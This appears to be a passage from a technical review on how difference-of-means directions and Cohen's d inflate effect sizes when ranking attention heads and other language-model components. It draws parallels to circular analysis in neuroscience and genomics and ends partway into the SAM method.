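# Inflated effect sizes when ranking model components by difference-of-means directions

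## How components are ranked along a difference-of-means direction

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A large language model has thousands of these parts, so researchers need a way to narrow the search for those that matter for a given behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. A common method is to run the model on two groups of prompts that differ in that behaviour, average the model's internal activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers rank the parts by how strongly they separate the two groups along it. The method needs no training and only one pass through the model per prompt, but it can give high scores to parts that have little or nothing to do with the behaviour, mostly for statistical reasons.

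### The residual stream and the direction

Language models of the transformer type process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer contains a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write the step from one layer to the next as

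xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Wₕaₕ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the stream entering layer l, aₕ is the short vector that head h computes, Wₕ is the matrix that maps it to the full width of the stream, and mₗ is the output of the MLP layer. Applying the equation at each layer in turn shows that the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer up to that point. A component is any part that a researcher can score separately, usually a head or an MLP layer. It can also be a sparse-autoencoder feature, one of the learned and rarely active units into which some researchers decompose an activation.

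The two groups of prompts are the contrast sets, with n prompts in each. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless instructions. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) compared social-media posts about self-harm with control posts. Dutta and colleagues split mathematics problems by whether the model had answered them correctly. All three teams recorded activations at the last token of the input, when the model has processed the whole text.

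If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations on the two sets of prompts, the difference-of-means direction is their difference r = μ₁ − μ₂ scaled to length one, u = r / |r|. The projection of an activation is its dot product with u, which gives one number per prompt. Even an arbitrary split of prompts yields such a direction, because the averages of two finite sets are almost never exactly equal.

### Why raw contributions add up

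A component's raw contribution is the difference between the two sets in its average projection. Writing rₖ for the difference between component k's average outputs on the two sets, the raw contribution is cₖ = u · rₖ. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, r is the sum of all the rₖ (counting the embedding as a component), and so

Σₖ cₖ = u · r = |r|

The raw contributions therefore sum to the total difference between the sets. Siu and colleagues divide each contribution by |r| once more to express it as a share of that total. In the four models they studied, the attention and MLP blocks they selected made up 50–63% of the direction, and the components they left out made up the rest. Shares can be negative, as they were for the MLP layers at depths 12 and 14 in Qwen3-4B, so the positive shares in such a model can sum to more than 100%.

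Additivity is useful for checking the code. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that grade answers, projects every component onto the grading model's own weight vector and tests that the contributions plus a constant match the model's score to floating-point precision. The arithmetic is the same for a difference-of-means direction. The library's documentation correctly calls this kind of attribution "purely observational", because an exact sum confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence that any single component affects what the model does.

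Components' contributions add up exactly in the raw stream at the point where the researcher reads it, but layer normalization complicates this. Most transformers rescale the stream before a component reads it and again before the model produces its output. The scaling factor is computed from the stream itself, so it depends on every component. As *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains, enlarging one component's output shrinks all the others after normalization, and removing one amplifies the rest. The contributions still add up after normalization only if the researcher records each prompt's scaling factor and treats it as a constant.

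Holding the layer normalization scaling factor constant can be a poor approximation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures each head's direct effect on the model's output in two ways, by an attribution that holds the scaling factor constant and by the actual change when the head's output is subtracted from the final stream. The two measures differed by about 49% of the effect on average (95% confidence interval 30–66%), and by 0% in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. These figures concern output scores, not projections onto a difference-of-means direction, so they are only a rough guide here. Still, a head that supplies 5% of the difference between the sets may not account for 5% of that difference's effect on what the model does next.

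### One shared direction, or one for each head

Researchers use the phrase "ranking heads by a difference-of-means direction" for two procedures with rather different statistical properties.

In the shared-direction procedure, the researcher fits a single direction in the residual stream and projects every component's output onto it. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), called this "direct feature attribution" and used it to pick out the eight heads with the highest projection on harmful instructions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise scores each head by its mean projection onto a target direction. Mean projection differs from raw contribution because a head that adds the same large amount along the direction for every prompt, harmful or harmless, has a high mean projection but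 a raw contribution of zero. To rank heads by how much they separate the two sets, the researcher has to subtract each head's mean projection on the other set, as Siu and colleagues do.

In the per-head procedure, the researcher fits a separate direction for each head, using that head's own short vector aₕ before the matrix Wₕ maps it into the stream. In COMPASS, a current example, Dutta and colleagues asked a model for direct answers to mathematics problems, graded them, and computed for each head the unit vector from its average activation on failed problems to its average on solved ones. For two of their three datasets, they balanced the fitting data at 800 solved and 800 failed problems. They set the size of the push in their intervention to a fixed number of standard deviations of the head's activations along its own direction.

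Because u · (Wₕaₕ) = (Wₕᵀu) · aₕ, projecting a head's output onto the shared direction u is the same as projecting aₕ onto Wₕᵀu, an axis that depends on the stream as a whole. The per-head procedure instead uses the axis that joins the head's own two averages. As a result, every head shows a positive separation on the prompts used to fit its axis, whereas a head can score zero or below along a shared direction. Per-head separations also do not add up to |r|, since each lies along a different axis. If Wₕ maps the difference between a head's averages to a vector at right angles to u, the head can separate the sets widely along its own axis while adding nothing along the shared direction.

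Separation inside heads is also very common. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on every head of several models to predict whether a statement was true. They then replaced the best head in each layer with a random one and averaged over the layers. Accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a false statement above a true one, fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Averaging over layers will have softened the comparison, but because random heads score nearly as well as the best ones, a head's high score is weak evidence that the distinction is located there.

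Dutta and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They point out that a difference of means exists in every head, whether or not the head affects the output, so they rank heads by how well a push along the head's direction lines up with the tokens that tend to begin correct answers, rather than by separation. When they instead pushed the eight heads from which a classifier best predicted correctness, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 40.8% to 23.6%.

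### Cohen's d

Raw contributions are measured in the units of the model's activations, whose scale varies widely. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros applied one procedure to whole layers of four models and found raw separations from 3.1 in one model and dataset to 6,767 in another. Heads within a single model also differ in activation scale, as Dutta and colleagues note. Guo and colleagues call the raw separation of class means across heads "scale-sensitive", so they standardize each head's activations before fitting anything to them. Without some correction, ranking heads by raw separation may largely rank them by the size of their activations.

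The usual correction is to divide by the within-class standard deviation, the spread of a component's projection among prompts of the same set. With s₁ and s₂ for the spreads in the two sets, Cohen's d, or the standardized effect size, is

d = cₖ / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

A head with a raw contribution of 0.4 and a spread of 0.5 in both sets has d = 0.8. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls the absolute value of d the discriminability index, d′, and Guo and colleagues call d a pooled signal-to-noise ratio. They also give a formula for the chance that a random prompt from one set projects higher than a random prompt from the other. If the projections follow normal distributions, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 56% for d = 0.2, 64% for 0.5, 71% for 0.8 and 92% for 2.

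Unlike raw contributions, values of d do not add up. Suppose two heads each have a raw contribution of 1 and a spread of 1, so that each has d = 1. Their combined raw contribution is 2, but their combined spread depends on how their contributions correlate across prompts. The pair has d = 1.41 if the heads vary independently, d = 1 if they are perfectly correlated, and d = 4.47 if their correlation is −0.9. A head's d therefore cannot be read as a fraction of its layer's d.

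The denominator also needs checking whenever a paper reports d. COMPASS uses the standard deviation over all prompts together, which suits its purpose of setting the size of a push. But that standard deviation includes the gap between the sets. When the sets are the same size, dividing by it turns d into d/√(1 + d²/4), which cannot exceed 2. *Identity as Attractor* (2026), which compares distances between activations within a group and across groups, seems to do something similar. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two average distances are 0.0070 and 0.0221, with standard deviations of 0.0022 and 0.0039. The formula above gives a d of about 4.8, but the published value is 1.907, close to the 1.8 that the all-data denominator would produce.

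Jacob Cohen suggested reading a Cohen's d of 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Interpretability papers have adopted these thresholds. *Identity as Attractor* compares its values with 0.8, and Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros call the whole range from 0.71 to 1.26 "large-effect", although its lower end is below 0.8. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much inserting a few tokens raises the activation of sparse-autoencoder features. It describes even its lowest average, 0.521, as a medium effect, but that average uses only the best of several insertion strategies for each feature.

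Cohen proposed these thresholds for behavioural science, where the spread in the denominator comes from differences between people and from imprecise measurement. Neither source has a counterpart here. A model given the same prompt twice computes essentially the same activation, so the spread comes almost entirely from the variety of prompts the researcher chose. Prompts written from a single template will tend to give a smaller spread and a larger d than prompts collected from the open internet, even when the model is the same. In Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's results, Llama 3.2-3B had d = 1.14 on one collection of posts and 2.08 on another with cleaner labels and less figurative language. All four of their models had a higher d on the second collection, by between 0.47 and 1.08, so a threshold of 0.8 cannot mean the same thing on both.

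### A running example

The later calculations use an invented model with a residual stream of width 4,096 and 1,024 attention heads of dimension 128, arranged as 32 layers of 32. Each of the two contrast sets has 100 prompts. The proportions are realistic, since Guo and colleagues list the same grid of heads for Llama-3.1-8B. The shared-direction procedure estimates one direction of 4,096 numbers from the 200 prompts, while the per-head procedure estimates 1,024 directions of 128 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in all, from the same prompts.

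Suppose a researcher sorts the heads and finds one at the top with d = 1.5, nearly twice the "large" mark. A head can score this high for several reasons even if the researcher has not found a mechanism. The direction may partly reflect chance features of these 200 prompts, which inflate d when the researcher scores the heads on the same prompts. Braun found that, in a model of the same width, directions from 100 pairs of prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a 500-pair reference on most of 36 datasets, which is some evidence that the direction itself is stable. However, each pair differed only in its final answer, and the 100 pairs were drawn from the same 500, which raises the agreement. The head may also vary so little along the direction that dividing by its standard deviation turns a tiny difference in means into a large d. In addition, the largest of 1,024 scores will be high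 even if every score is noise. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) selects a maximum in this way, computing d along 150 principal components (the axes of greatest variance in the activations) and keeping the component with the largest absolute value. Finally, the prompt sets may differ in something besides the behaviour, such as length, topic or punctuation, in which case the head may separate them, even on new prompts, for a reason unrelated to the behaviour.

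## Fitting the direction and scoring it on the same prompts

If a researcher splits 200 similar prompts at random into two sets of 100, the difference-of-means direction points along the chance difference between their averages. Projecting the same 200 prompts onto that direction therefore separates the two sets, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the separation can be almost complete.

### How much separation noise produces

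In the simplest case, the noise is isotropic, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The difference between two averages of 100 prompts then has a standard error of σ√(2/100), or 0.141σ, in each coordinate. Along a direction chosen in advance, these errors mostly cancel, and the sets typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. The fitted direction gives each coordinate a weight with the same sign as its error, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Across 4,096 coordinates, they form a vector of length √4,096 × 0.141σ = 9.05σ. The spread of the prompts along that vector is still σ, so Cohen's d is about 9.

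Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a set. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of its eigenvalues and equals the total variance. The following derivation assumes that the sets have no true difference.

1. Each average has covariance Σ/n, so their difference r has mean zero and covariance (2/n)Σ. Its expected squared length is (2/n) tr Σ.
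2. The separation along the fitted direction u = r/|r| is u · r = |r|, or about √((2/n) tr Σ).
3. The within-class variance along u is uᵀΣu = rᵀΣr / |r|². The numerator has expected value (2/n) tr Σ², so the ratio is about tr Σ² / tr Σ.
4. Dividing the squared separation by this variance gives d² ≈ (2/n) (tr Σ)² / tr Σ².

The last fraction is the participation ratio (PR), which counts the dimensions that carry the variance. Hence

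d ≈ √(2 × PR / n)

| Noise | Participation ratio | d with 100 prompts per set | Prompts per set needed for d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated activations | 50 | 1.0 | 2,500 |
| Isotropic, one head | 128 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| Isotropic, whole stream | 4,096 | 9.05 | 204,800 |

The head with d = 1.5 in the running example now looks much less impressive, because under the per-head procedure a typical head with isotropic noise would score 1.6 with no signal at all. Real heads usually have a participation ratio lower than their dimension, but even a ratio of 50 gives d = 1.0, above Cohen's mark for a large effect. Adding prompts reduces the inflation only slowly. With the 800 problems per set that Dutta and colleagues used, an isotropic 128-dimensional head with no signal would still score 0.57.

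Statisticians met the same problem in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, traced it to terms in the squared distance between two averages that multiply an observation by itself. These terms add (2/n) tr Σ to the expected value whether or not the groups differ. Chen and Qin drop them and keep only products of different observations, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared distance. Lu and Qiao (2018), in *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data*, warn that when the dimension far exceeds the sample size, the distance between classes comes mainly from error summed over the dimensions. For labelled data, they recommend a test that refits the direction under shuffled labels.

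### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes Gaussian data, equal covariances in the two sets and many dimensions. Gaussian data make the sample averages independent of the sample spreads, so the measured standard deviation along u is a reliable estimate of the true one. The expected values in steps 1 and 3 hold for any distribution with finite variance. If the covariances differ but the sets are the same size, the formula still holds with Σ replaced by the average of the two covariances.

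Having many dimensions matters more, because the derivation replaces random quantities with their expected values. This is safe only if no small group of directions dominates the variance. Chen and Qin's test needs the same condition, written as tr Σ⁴ being small compared with (tr Σ²)². At the opposite extreme, with all the variance in one direction, the formula gives 0.14 while the true average is 0.11. That error is harmless, but between the extremes individual results can differ considerably from the formula.

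The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. A hundred prompts written from 20 templates behave like a smaller sample, which makes the bias worse. Matched pairs, such as a harmful and a harmless request with otherwise identical wording, reduce the bias because the noise they share cancels in the difference. If the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every direction, the noise score falls to about a third of the formula's value.

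The participation ratio is also easy to underestimate. The within-class covariance from 200 prompts has at most 198 nonzero eigenvalues, so the participation ratio computed from it cannot exceed 198, even if the true value is much higher. For isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate would be about 189, and the researcher would predict a noise score of 1.9 instead of the actual 9.05. When the true value is 50, the estimate is about 40, which is tolerable. Chen and Qin's estimator of tr Σ², which again leaves out each observation's product with itself, avoids most of this error.

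### Components compared with themselves

In the per-head procedure, the formula applies directly to each head, with the head's own participation ratio. In the shared-direction procedure it applies to the stream as a whole, and single components inherit the bias in a different way. Because r is the sum of the components' own differences rₖ, component k's raw contribution expands to

cₖ = rₖ · r / |r| = (|rₖ|² + Σⱼ≠ₖ rₖ · rⱼ) / |r|

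The term |rₖ|² is the product of rₖ with itself, so it is positive even when rₖ is pure noise. If the components' noise is independent, the remaining products average to zero. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains bias in distances between patterns of brain activity the same way: the bias comes from multiplying noise by itself, since products of independent noise have an expected value of zero.

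Write σₖ² for the component's total noise variance and σ² for that of the whole stream. By step 1 above, |rₖ|² is about (2/n)σₖ² and |r|² about (2/n)σ², so the component's expected share of the direction, cₖ/|r|, is σₖ²/σ². On pure noise, in other words, a component's share of the direction is simply its share of the variance. To get d, assume that the component's noise has the same shape as the total, only smaller. Its standard deviation along u is then σₖ/σ times that of the stream, and dividing gives

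dₖ ≈ (σₖ/σ) × √(2 × PR / n)

When there is no true difference, the ranking tends to list the noisiest components first. If 1,024 heads have equal variance, the factor σₖ/σ is 1/32 for each head. At a participation ratio of 50, the bias is then 0.03, which is negligible next to the sampling error of 0.14. Isotropic noise in all 4,096 dimensions would raise the bias to 0.28. For a component that holds half the variance, such as an MLP layer with unusually large outputs, the factor is 0.71. At a participation ratio of 50, that component would show d = 0.71 even with no true difference.

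The figure for equal heads depends on their noise being independent, which is doubtful in a transformer because later heads take the output of earlier ones as input. In general, the factor is the correlation between the component's noise and that of the whole stream. If the noise in every pair of the 1,024 heads has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because all the heads respond to prompt length, the factor rises from 0.03 to 0.32. At a participation ratio of 50, every head then has an expected d of about 0.3.

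A closely related bias arises when biologists sort cells into types by gene activity and then ask which genes differ between the types. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes, all drawn from one distribution. They used an algorithm to divide the cells into two clusters, then tested each gene for a difference between the clusters. All five genes had small p-values because the algorithm had used those same genes to separate the cells.

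### Held-out prompts and cross-fitting

The most direct remedy is to fit the direction on some prompts and score the components on others. The noise in the new prompts is independent of the direction, so a component with no true difference has an expected score of zero. This removes the bias from fitting noise and also the part of the self-comparison that comes from noise, even if the components are correlated. Neufeld and colleagues could not use this remedy because their cells had no labels, and assigning new cells to a type would have required using the new data. A researcher who wrote the contrast sets does not have this problem, because they know every prompt's label.

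Scoring on fresh prompts makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a head has isotropic noise in 128 dimensions and a true separation of d = 0.8 along its best direction. A researcher who fits and scores on the same 100 prompts per set will measure about √(0.8² + 1.6²) = 1.79. The fitted direction has a cosine of only 0.8/1.79 = 0.45 with the best one, so it separates fresh prompts by 0.36. That value is correct for the fitted direction but understates what the head encodes. If the researcher instead splits the original 100 prompts, using half for fitting and half for scoring, the expected score drops to 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.2, so a real effect that is conventionally "large" could easily be mistaken for no effect.

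Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. The researcher divides each set into, say, five parts, fits the direction on four, measures the separation on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored once. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use it for this reason in a related problem, training one classifier to detect another's errors. For the head above, each direction is now fitted on 80 prompts per set, and the expected score rises to 0.33. Precision improves less than it appears to, because each part also helps fit the directions used to score the others. With isotropic noise and no true difference, the standard error of the combined score is about 0.20, whereas treating the 100 prompts per set as independent would give 0.14.

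For raw separations, an even simpler method from neuroscience is to split the data into halves A and B and use the dot product of the two mean differences, r_A · r_B, to estimate the squared distance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) recommends a product of this kind partly because the ordinary distance grows with noise, which distorts comparisons between brain regions with different noise levels. Model components also differ in noise level. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that adding distances between conditions within each half lowers the variance and leaves the estimate unbiased. On recordings of brain activity, their version was slightly more reliable across sessions than the standard one. Their version requires random assignment to the halves, so that noise in one condition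 is unrelated to noise in the other. Matched prompt pairs should stay in the same half, because otherwise the two halves share noise, but keeping them together breaks this requirement.

### Leaving the component out of the direction

A component can score highly even on held-out prompts because its own real difference between the two prompt sets largely determines the direction. Suppose one set has longer prompts and an MLP layer responds strongly to length. That layer's difference may dominate r, and if so the layer will score highly on new prompts too. To check whether component k's difference points the same way as the rest of the model's, the researcher can score it along a direction rebuilt from r − rₖ, which leaves out k's own contribution. This takes one subtraction per component and needs no extra prompts.

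Rebuilding the direction without the scored component removes the term |rₖ|², whether it comes from noise or from signal, but does not remove noise that the component shares with others. In the example of 1,024 heads with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, leaving out the scored head lowers the factor only from 0.318 to 0.315. This method also cannot help in the per-head procedure, which builds each direction only from the head's own activations. To protect against both shared noise and self-comparison, a researcher has to build the reduced direction on one group of prompts and score the component on another.

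The scores also change meaning, because each component now has its own direction and the contributions no longer sum to |r|. Neufeld and colleagues considered a similar scheme, in which half the genes define the variable used to test the other half. They found it valid but "fundamentally unsatisfactory" for biologists who want to test every gene against the same variable. A more serious problem arises if a single component supplies the whole difference between the sets. The rebuilt direction then contains only noise, and that component scores about zero. The method therefore measures agreement with the other components and can miss the most important one. It works better as a check on a suspiciously dominant component than as the ranking itself.

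### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain-imaging researchers argued over the same error in 2009. They measure activity in tens of thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, select those that respond to a task and then report how strongly the selected voxels respond. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) defined "double dipping" as using the same data for both steps when the result is not independent of the selection. They count weighting as a continuous form of selection, so the problem extends to the difference-of-means direction, which assigns a weight to every coordinate. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, they found that 57, or 42%, contained at least one such analysis. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortion may have been small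 or irrelevant to those claims.

In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all the data and then divided the data into training and test halves. A simple classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object people were looking at and which of two judgments they were making, each with over 90% accuracy. The same steps gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels using only independent data, accuracy on the judgment fell to chance, while accuracy on the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. A researcher who picks the top attention heads using all 200 prompts and then splits the prompts to fit and score directions makes the same mistake, even if the later split is clean.

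The dispute began with Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their correlations between brain activity and personality measures, and received answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues considered such correlations almost meaningless.

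Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain for reliable correlations is a valid single test, and that the reported values only describe what the search found. They estimated the inflation at about 0.12. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”*, answered that the inflation varies too much between studies for one average to be useful. The only reanalysis they knew of had lowered a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, and the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

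Much of the disagreement was about whether a study aims to detect an effect or to measure it. In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman thought that a properly corrected search establishes that some voxels have a nonzero correlation, but that the reported correlation will be "radically inflated". They suggested a model that estimates all voxels together and pulls uncertain values towards the overall average. Researchers from both sides later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010) and agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. One of them, Thomas Nichols, pointed out that the bias shrinks as the true effect grows. The noise formula shows this too. In the isotropic head above, a true d of 0.8 appears as 1.79, but a true d of 4 appears as 4.31.

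The joint paper also allows researchers to select and estimate on the same data if they can show that the estimate is independent of the selection. For example, if the data are Gaussian and the two sets have equal sizes and covariances, a researcher can keep the heads whose two set averages have the largest sum along a direction fixed beforehand, without biasing the difference between those averages. With 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, this selection does bias the difference, for a reason that Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain for voxels. The harmless average is noisier because it comes from fewer prompts, so selection favours heads in which that average is too high by chance, and the difference comes out too low.

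The prompts used to fit a difference-of-means direction can't also be used to measure how well it separates the two sets, because the fit selects for the same difference that the researcher reports. Repeating the fit under shuffled labels can still show whether a head separates the sets by more than chance, but measuring the size of the separation requires prompts that were not used in the fit or the selection.

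## Choosing between raw and standardized scores

Scoring on held-out prompts removes the bias from fitting the direction, but Cohen's d still divides the difference in means by the standard deviation. A component that barely changes the residual stream can therefore have a large d if its output varies even less within each group.

Suppose the two sets differ by 10 units along the direction. Head A has a raw contribution of 0.02 and a within-class standard deviation of 0.004, so its d is 5. Head B has a raw contribution of 2.0 and a within-class standard deviation of 2.0, so its d is 1. Ranking by d puts A far ahead of B, although A accounts for 0.2% of the difference and B accounts for 20%. An equal split among 1,024 heads would give each about 0.1%, so A's contribution is unremarkable.

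Both values of d are correct. A's projection alone is almost always enough to tell the sets apart, since a random prompt from one set projects higher than a random prompt from the other 99.98% of the time. For B the figure is 76%. But later layers read the whole stream, which also contains the output of every other component. If the stream has a standard deviation of 5 along the direction, its d is 2. Subtracting only A's output lowers this to 1.996, while subtracting only B's lowers it to 1.75, assuming that B varies independently of the rest.

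Recent papers have ranked components in both ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that behave harmfully in general after training on a narrow task. It inserts each head's output from such a model into the original model, measures how far the stream turns towards a direction associated with the harmful behaviour, and keeps the five heads with the largest raw average. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* instead keeps the 100 features with the highest d, whose average d ranges from 0.675 to 1.043 depending on the model, layer and dataset. Two other metrics, the area under the ROC curve and the ratio of firing frequencies, gave similar results, but they also ignore how large the activations are. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) combines the approaches by keeping both the heads that pass a significance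 test and those with the largest raw contributions.

### Where small denominators come from

Multiplying a head's entire output by 0.001 leaves its d unchanged, because its raw contribution and spread shrink by the same factor. Almost inactive heads can therefore rank alongside the most active ones. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which examines how a model distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones, finds that a few heads dominate and most add little to the residual stream. Its score multiplies a head's projection by the relative weight of the head and its layer, so a nearly inactive head cannot rank highly.

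In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), replacing a head's attention pattern with a fixed one tended to raise the model's prediction error less when the head's pattern varied little. The rank correlation between variability and the increase in error was 0.72 across 118 heads, and 0.54 after adjusting for layer and for how widely each head spread its attention. Some heads may be exceptions, but this correlation is a reason to doubt a ranking that puts the least variable heads first.

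Templated prompts make the spread small even in active heads. When every prompt in a set ends with the same words, a head that attends mainly to those words produces nearly the same output each time. If one set ends with a full stop and the other with a question mark, the head may add a tiny constant offset to one set. Dividing that offset by a spread near zero can make d arbitrarily large.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) computed regression coefficients on unusually uniform prompts, in groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. These coefficients divide a covariance by a variance, so they are even more sensitive to small spreads than d. For the features with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small push along the feature, depending on the model.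 Small variances explain only part of this gap, because the coefficients also include the effects of other activations that vary with the feature.

Researchers who use language models in place of survey participants have run into the same problem. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the two lowest temperatures, the answers varied so little that 12 effect sizes exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. In the Many Labs project, which repeated such studies with people, no effect size exceeded 2.

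Sparse-autoencoder features that rarely fire are a less obvious case. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that 99.3% of the features in a standard autoencoder fired at least once in a million tokens, but that about three-quarters fired so seldom that it counted them as nearly dead. Suppose a feature fires at a fixed level on a fraction p of the prompts in one set and never in the other. Its raw contribution is proportional to p and its spread in the first set to √(p(1 − p)), so the level cancels and

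d = √(2p / (1 − p))

The standardized difference d is 0.47 if the feature fires on 10% of the prompts in the first set, 1.41 at 50% and 4.24 at 90%. Rare firing keeps d low because the mean difference shrinks faster than the spread. Other denominators are riskier. For example, dividing by the spread in the second set alone would mean dividing by zero, because the feature never fires there. Even with the usual denominator, a feature that fires very weakly on 90% of the first set scores as high as one that fires strongly on the same prompts.

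With few prompts, the estimated standard deviation can also be too small by chance, which inflates d. If each set has only five prompts and the projections are normally distributed, the estimate has about a 1.9% chance of being less than half the true value. At that rate, about 19 of 1,024 heads would have their d at least doubled. With 100 prompts per set, the estimate is usually within about 5% of the true value, so this problem almost disappears.

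Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, show that sample size can determine which score works better, although their models estimate people's ages from medical data. They ranked training samples by influence on either d or the raw difference to find those that weakened the separation between patients and healthy controls. With 1,000 patients, removing the samples chosen by d gave slightly better separation on new cases than removing those chosen by the raw difference, by 0.007 to 0.033 in d. With 84 patients, the raw difference did better by 0.043 to 0.079, because the information about spread was mostly sampling noise.

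Numerical precision also limits how small a spread can be measured. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. If A's projections lie near 3 and the researcher stores them in this format, that gap is four times A's standard deviation. Rounding can then make every projection in a set identical, giving a spread of zero. Higher precision helps, unless the code computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For projections near 30, the squares are near 900, where neighbouring 32-bit values are about 0.00006 apart. A's variance is only 0.000016, so the subtraction can return zero or even a negative number. Rerunning the same prompts with a different batch size shows how much of the measured spread is numerical noise.

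### Standardizing across components

Some researchers convert scores to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores across all components, rather than dividing each score by that component's own spread. This doesn't change the ranking within a run, because every score is shifted and scaled by the same amounts, but it causes problems when a researcher compares runs.

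In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B answers introspective questions, such as what fascinates it. They divided its answers to these questions into 1,633 that used a cluster of philosophical words and 367 that did not, and added a third group of 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as recipes. They ranked about 32,000 sparse-autoencoder features by the average of two z-scores, which compared the first group with each of the other two. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels 200 times. The z-scored statistic was larger under the shuffled labels than under the real ones.

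Shuffling can raise the top z-score because it removes the real differences from every feature at once, which also shrinks the standard deviation across features. Suppose the largest difference in the real data is 20 and the standard deviation across features is 2, for a z-score of 10. After shuffling, the largest difference might be only 0.6, but if the standard deviation falls to 0.04, the z-score rises to 15. The z-score measures how far the top feature stands out from the others in the same run, so a few noisy features can have high z-scores when the rest are close to zero.

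Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used the largest raw difference between the first and third groups as their test statistic. It was 31.55 in the real data. In the shuffled data it averaged 1.43, with 95% of values between 0.60 and 3.34, and none of the 200 shuffles reached 31.55. The feature with that difference ranked only 15th by the combined z-score, while the top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note that the test is still valid because it compares one maximum with other maxima. However, it did not test their top-ranked feature, though 11.87 is also well above the shuffled range.

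Cohen's d does not fail in this way, because shuffling mixes the two sets, which can only widen a component's spread on average. Head A's standard deviation, for example, would rise from 0.004 to about 0.011. With a raw maximum, however, the features with the largest and noisiest activations set the threshold for all the others, so a small but real difference may never reach it.

### Remedies from genomics

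Geneticists faced the choice between raw and standardized scores around 2000, when microarrays began to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once in only a handful of samples. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, compared about 6,800 genes in irradiated and unirradiated human cells, with four measurements of each. Genes with low activity sometimes had a very small spread by chance, which made their standardized scores unstable. The method they proposed, SAM, adds a constant s₀ to the denominator:

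score = raw difference / (s + s₀)

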